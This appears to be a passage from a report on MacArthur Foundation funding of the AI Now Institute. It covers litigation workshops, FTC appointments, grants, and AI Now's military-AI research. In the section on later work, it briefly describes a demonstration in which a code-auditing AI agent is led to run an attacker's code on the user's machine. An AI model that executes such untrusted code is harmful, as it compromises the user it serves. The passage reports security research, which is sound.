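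Four of the report's ten recommendations address this problem. Richardson and colleagues wanted prosecutors to open their files to the defence in cases involving algorithms and to treat algorithmic evidence as covered by Brady, courts to update their rules on sharing evidence, and defence lawyers to receive training. Another three recommendations advised lawyers to judge a lawsuit by whether it changes the agency as well as the software, to use it to publicise the experiences of people harmed, and to track vendors that move a discredited product elsewhere. The Idaho and Arkansas cases support the first of these three especially well.

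The remaining three urged other states to copy Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. The law applies to private organisations, so it is an odd model for controlling government algorithms. Richardson and colleagues recognised this and recommended adding strong limits on government use.

### The Berlin meeting

The European workshop that MacArthur agreed to fund was almost certainly a two-day meeting in Berlin in November 2019. AI Now organised it with the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights in Europe, and Mozilla hosted it. Jansen Reventlow (2019), in *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights*, called it the "European litigating algorithms" meeting and said it built on AI Now's series. She wrote this on 8 November, before the meeting, and described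 it as finished on 18 November. A five-month grant that began around mid-June could cover both the June workshop and this meeting.

Neither of her posts mentions MacArthur, so the evidence for the link is the matching name, place and dates. The foundation probably paid only part of the cost, since AI Now had two partners in Berlin. Jansen Reventlow (2019) reports in *Litigating algorithms* that lawyers from the US, Europe and Latin America compared cases on subjects ranging from Google search results to Medicaid, and suggested ways to strengthen ongoing lawsuits. The organisers planned a joint publication for spring 2020.

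The meeting led to a three-day online workshop in October 2020, which had 30 participants and grew out of a request made in Berlin, according to *Tackling AI in the Time of COVID* (McCully, 2020). Lawyers who had worked on the SyRI and Medicaid cases, among others, shared their tactics for use against pandemic technology.

### What lawyers and courts did with the reports

There is more evidence that lawyers read the reports than that they used them in court. Washington State's courts host a copy of the 2018 report on their website, and a page titled *Electronic Frontier Foundation* from ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, reprints an extract. No known court decision relies on either report, and Winmill's 2025 contempt order doesn't cite them.

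The workshops also came too late to have won the best-known cases. Winmill ruled against Idaho's formula more than two years before the first workshop, and the Houston and Washington decisions also preceded it. Oregon gave way because of the Idaho ruling, which did not depend on AI Now. In these cases, the lawyers were teaching AI Now and each other what had already worked.

The workshops are more likely to have had some influence on the Dutch case. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Anton Ekker, spoke at the June 2019 workshop, four months before his court hearing, and McCully later listed the case among the successes. But the plaintiffs had already sued, and there is no published account of Ekker changing his arguments because of the workshop.

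MacArthur's funding for the workshops was small compared with the cost of the lawsuits. The US District Court for the District of Idaho awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for about four years of work on K.W. v. Armstrong, roughly seven times what MacArthur gave for all three workshops. MacArthur's money helped lawyers share what they had learned, which may have saved some of them time, but others paid for the cases.

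## Leaving New York University and MacArthur's return, 2021–2026

### From university centre to separate charity

In November 2021, three senior people at AI Now took advisory posts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Meredith Whittaker, by then AI Now's faculty director, became senior adviser on AI to the agency's chair, Lina Khan. Amba Kak, AI Now's director of global policy, and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar, also became senior advisers on AI. The FTC said they would join an informal AI Strategy Group and work with its technologists and policy staff. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the hires as a likely sign that the agency would pay more attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

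AI Now became independent of NYU in mid-2022. Kak and Myers West now run it, and Whittaker, who became president of the messaging app Signal, is its chief adviser. AI Now has not publicly explained why it left, and NYU does not appear to have done so either. MacArthur's $1.5 million grant had probably ended shortly before, but nothing published connects the move to the end of the grant or to the FTC posts.

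In its statement that it is independent, AI Now also says it takes no money from corporate donors. This was a change from its years at NYU, when its supporters included Microsoft Research and DeepMind. The rule does not cover foundations built on technology fortunes. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, AI Now's funders in June 2024 included the Omidyar Network and Luminate, both founded by Pierre Omidyar.

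After leaving New York University, AI Now needed another organisation to receive its grants. Aspiration was receiving them by February 2023, when the Ford Foundation's grant *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* began. It is unclear who handled AI Now's money from mid-2022 until then. Ford approved $300,000 in March 2023 and added $275,000 in February 2024, for a total of $575,000 over 26 months.

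AI Now then set up its own charity, AI Now Institute Inc. The institute confirms that it has 501(c)(3) status but doesn't say when it received it, so the June 2025 date still depends on Holdings, a commercial directory. AI Now's website still named Aspiration as its fiscal sponsor in about November 2025, the month Ford made a grant directly to the new charity. The website may have been out of date, or Aspiration may still have been managing older grants.

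### Criticism of the FTC appointments

Conservative media criticised the appointments. In late 2023, Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* reported that the FTC had brought in at least five AI Now staff, including everyone then on the institute's team page. Fox mainly objected that a small set of progressive donors, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, Omidyar's organisations and Ford, funded several groups whose staff had moved into the agency. It also reported that in August 2022 the FTC had widened Kak's and Myers West's job descriptions to include support for enforcement cases.

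Fox also pointed out that the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric data about a month after an April 2023 AI Now report called for stricter rules on the subject. A month is a short time for a federal agency to write a policy, so the report is unlikely to have prompted it. But the advisers did not need a report to influence the FTC. The agency credited AI Now people with helping on policy and messaging in two website posts and a report to Congress.

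The FTC refused to comment to Fox, and AI Now did not respond. The American Economic Liberties Project, another group in the story, said that the agency was right to hire people committed to its mission, "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". That reply answers a charge of corporate influence better than Fox's charge about donors.

According to InfluenceWatch, the *Daily Wire* made a similar case against Omidyar's network in June 2024, after the AI Strategy Group had disbanded. Neither account gives much attention to MacArthur, which is reasonable because MacArthur was not among the four donors Fox counted on AI Now's website in 2023, and InfluenceWatch listed it as a past funder in June 2024. These listings also make it less likely that MacArthur gave AI Now a grant in those years that is missing from MacArthur's public lists.

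### MacArthur's change of strategy

While AI Now was changing its legal form, MacArthur was changing what it wanted to fund. Its technology programme adopted its first strategy in 2020, when, by the foundation's account, the people working on AI's social effects did not see themselves as belonging to one field. The aim was to build that field. In the version that the MacArthur Foundation updated in June 2022, the programme sought to strengthen an "ecosystem" of organisations through five approaches:

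- supporting a diverse range of groups
- connecting them with each other
- research on technology's social effects
- movement building by historically marginalised people
- work on laws and standards that protect civil and human rights

MacArthur gave general support to selected groups that typically worked on at least two of these. AI Now did research and policy work, so it seems to have qualified. But the foundation made grants by invitation only, and it has not said why it made no new award to AI Now under this strategy until 2025.

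Eric Sears, now the programme's director, and Leah Castleberry, a programme officer, explained the new five-year strategy. They wrote that a field now existed, though a fragile one, and that a handful of companies were setting the direction of AI. The strategy therefore concentrates on evaluation, which assesses a system's performance and risks, and on auditing, which checks a system against set standards or rules. Sears and Castleberry did not trust AI companies to establish these methods themselves. MacArthur would pay for research on the methods, for work on AI laws and their enforcement, and for networks of practitioners in fields such as healthcare and education.

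The programme also allowed for "exploratory work" outside this core, initially on linguistic diversity in AI and "the intersection of AI, national security, and geopolitics". Sears and Castleberry were sceptical of the idea that countries are in a race to build the most advanced AI, an idea they thought mainly helped companies' profits. AI Now had been making much the same argument.

The two organisations agreed less on auditing. In its 2023 report on the industry, AI Now called for regulation stronger than audits, according to InfluenceWatch. This is a difference of emphasis, since MacArthur's strategy also covers the enforcement of laws, but it suggests that AI Now had not shaped its positions to suit MacArthur.

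### The 2025 and 2026 awards

The MacArthur Foundation describes its $300,000 award in 2025 as flexible support for AI Now "as it continues to build its work focused on AI, national security, and geopolitics", which matches the exploratory subject almost word for word. The award may have come before the strategy was public, because the explanation of the strategy mentions Humanity AI, which launched in autumn 2025. MacArthur had already funded related work in 2024, when it gave $250,000 to Kaiji, another Aspiration project, which looks at relations across the Pacific through technology and policy.

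The $2 million grant announced in February 2026, to help "scale" AI Now's work on national security, continues the same line of funding with a much larger sum. That batch also included a similar grant of $1 million to New America, a Washington think tank, for an international dialogue and related work on AI and geopolitics. Both grants were described as "exploratory" despite their size.

Between February 2023 and March 2025, Ford paid AI Now about $265,000 a year, and its November 2025 grant was $367,500 for one year. By that standard, the 2025 MacArthur award was an ordinary size for AI Now. The 2026 award is more than twice the total Ford has given AI Now since 2023. Spread over about five and a half years, it would provide the same yearly amount as Ford's latest grant.

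The $2 million award from 2026 is easy to confuse with a smaller grant that AI Now received three months later, because both carry the Humanity AI name. The larger award is an aligned grant, which MacArthur chose and paid for itself.

AI Now received $500,000 in May 2026 from the coalition's pooled fund, so this is not a MacArthur grant. The MacArthur Foundation said at the launch that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that handles grants for other donors, manages the fund. The grant also has a different purpose, which the Ford Foundation describes as policy research on accountability for AI's effects on "labor, climate and government". The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, also received both a MacArthur grant and one from the pool.

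### National security work before the awards

AI Now was working on military AI before MacArthur returned. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, October 2024) argued that the debate about AI and weapons had focused on hypothetical cases, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and finding targets. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, is a safety engineer who worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems before joining OpenAI.

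The paper focused mainly on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies train them on huge amounts of data that include personal information, which an adversary could extract and use. The paper recommended keeping military models separate from commercial ones, according to the AI Now Institute's *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI*.

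Khlaaf and Myers West took the argument further that April in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). It is unclear whether MacArthur had already made its 2025 award. The paper starts with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower.

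No society has made such a decision about AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have used the supposed arms race with China to justify weak ones. They call this "safety revisionism" because the new standards use the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning.

Their best example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Engineers normally start with a limit that someone else has set, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. One common scale for these limits runs from level 1, where a safety system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, to level 4, where it may fail at most 0.01% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set the limit, which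 lets a developer choose the standard it has to meet. They also object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because without a number or a definition, no evidence could show that a company had kept them.

They reject general benchmarks as a test of military systems for the same reason. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would identify a target.

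This part of the argument is strong but mostly conceptual. The paper tests no military system, and its examples from Gaza come from journalists. One is an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as the standard. They reason that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a good average can hide new dangers. This is a fair warning about averages, but it does not help a commander who needs to know whether AI would kill fewer civilians by mistake than the existing human process does. They propose no limit of their own and want public bodies to set one, which they concede could take years or decades. They ask armed forces to keep their established testing standards in the meantime.

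### National security work after the awards

In November 2025 the AI Now Institute published *Fission for Algorithms*, a report on the weakening of nuclear regulation to meet the AI industry's demand for power. Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, AI Now's adviser on safety and security, support nuclear energy but worry about faster licensing and the use of language models in licensing. MacArthur made its first new award that same year, and the report may have come out during the award's term.

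Two publications clearly followed both awards. The AI Now Institute released *Double Agents*, which concerns AI agents used for cyber defence, on 8 July 2026. In a demonstration that AI Now called "Friendly Fire", an agent asked to check open-source code for security holes could end up running an attacker's code on the user's machine. The demonstration is more direct evidence than the 2025 paper offered, because it shows a specific failure.

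The other, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published on 28 July, is an interactive story made with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. It follows an invented military strike through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. In the story, a phone enters a monitored area around a disused community centre and sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo. Another system scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score.

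Each step seems defensible on its own, but each relies on the one before, and the analyst cannot read the dialect of the original message. If six stages were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all six would be right only about 74% of the time. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real errors are not independent and a later stage can sometimes catch an earlier mistake.

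Khlaaf defended the report in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview. She said people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, so keeping a human in charge offers less protection than it seems to. By contrast, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, says humans will always make the final decision and AI lets them make it faster.

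Her two real cases only partly support her argument. In one, a language model used by the Israeli military confused the Arabic for "payment" with a weapon's "payload", which put people on a target list. But somebody caught the error, which is the purpose of human review. The other was a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which she said caused 160 civilian casualties, though she acknowledged that no outsider knows whether AI played a part. She also put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30% to 60%, without naming a source. Accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task, so that range is hard to apply to any particular system.

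The staff listed on AI Now's website also grew, from 14 people in about November 2025 to 21 a year later, including a senior fellow for economic and national security and an adviser on geopolitics. That fits with a grant meant to scale up this work, but some of the new posts are in healthcare and data centres, and AI Now had other funders too. The publication dates also leave the grant's effect uncertain. MacArthur's money could have paid for the 2026 work, but AI Now was already publishing this line of research in 2024, so the grant cannot have started it.

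### Is the money earmarked?

The AI Now Institute says that its funding is generally "not earmarked to specific projects" and does not shape its findings. MacArthur's description of the 2025 award is compatible with this only because it names a subject rather than a project. The award was flexible, so AI Now could presumably have spent it on other work. Still, of the six recent awards that the MacArthur Foundation lists under Aspiration, only AI Now's is described as both flexible and meant to help build a particular subject.

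The 2026 award is harder to reconcile with AI Now's statement. MacArthur announced it for national security work and did not call it flexible. The foundation's stated preference for general support does not show whether this award is flexible, because MacArthur applies that preference to groups that work across several of its main approaches and lists exploratory funding separately. If the grant agreement limits spending to national security, AI Now could still choose its own projects and reach its own conclusions within that subject, but it could not spend the money on, say, its healthcare work.

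MacArthur's two awards make up roughly 70%, by value, of the publicly disclosed grants to AI Now in 2025 and 2026, which also include $367,500 from Ford and $500,000 from the pooled fund. The true share is lower because the institute has other supporters whose contributions are unknown. AI Now may well be right that funders do not dictate its findings, but a large grant for one subject can still change how much work an organisation does on it.
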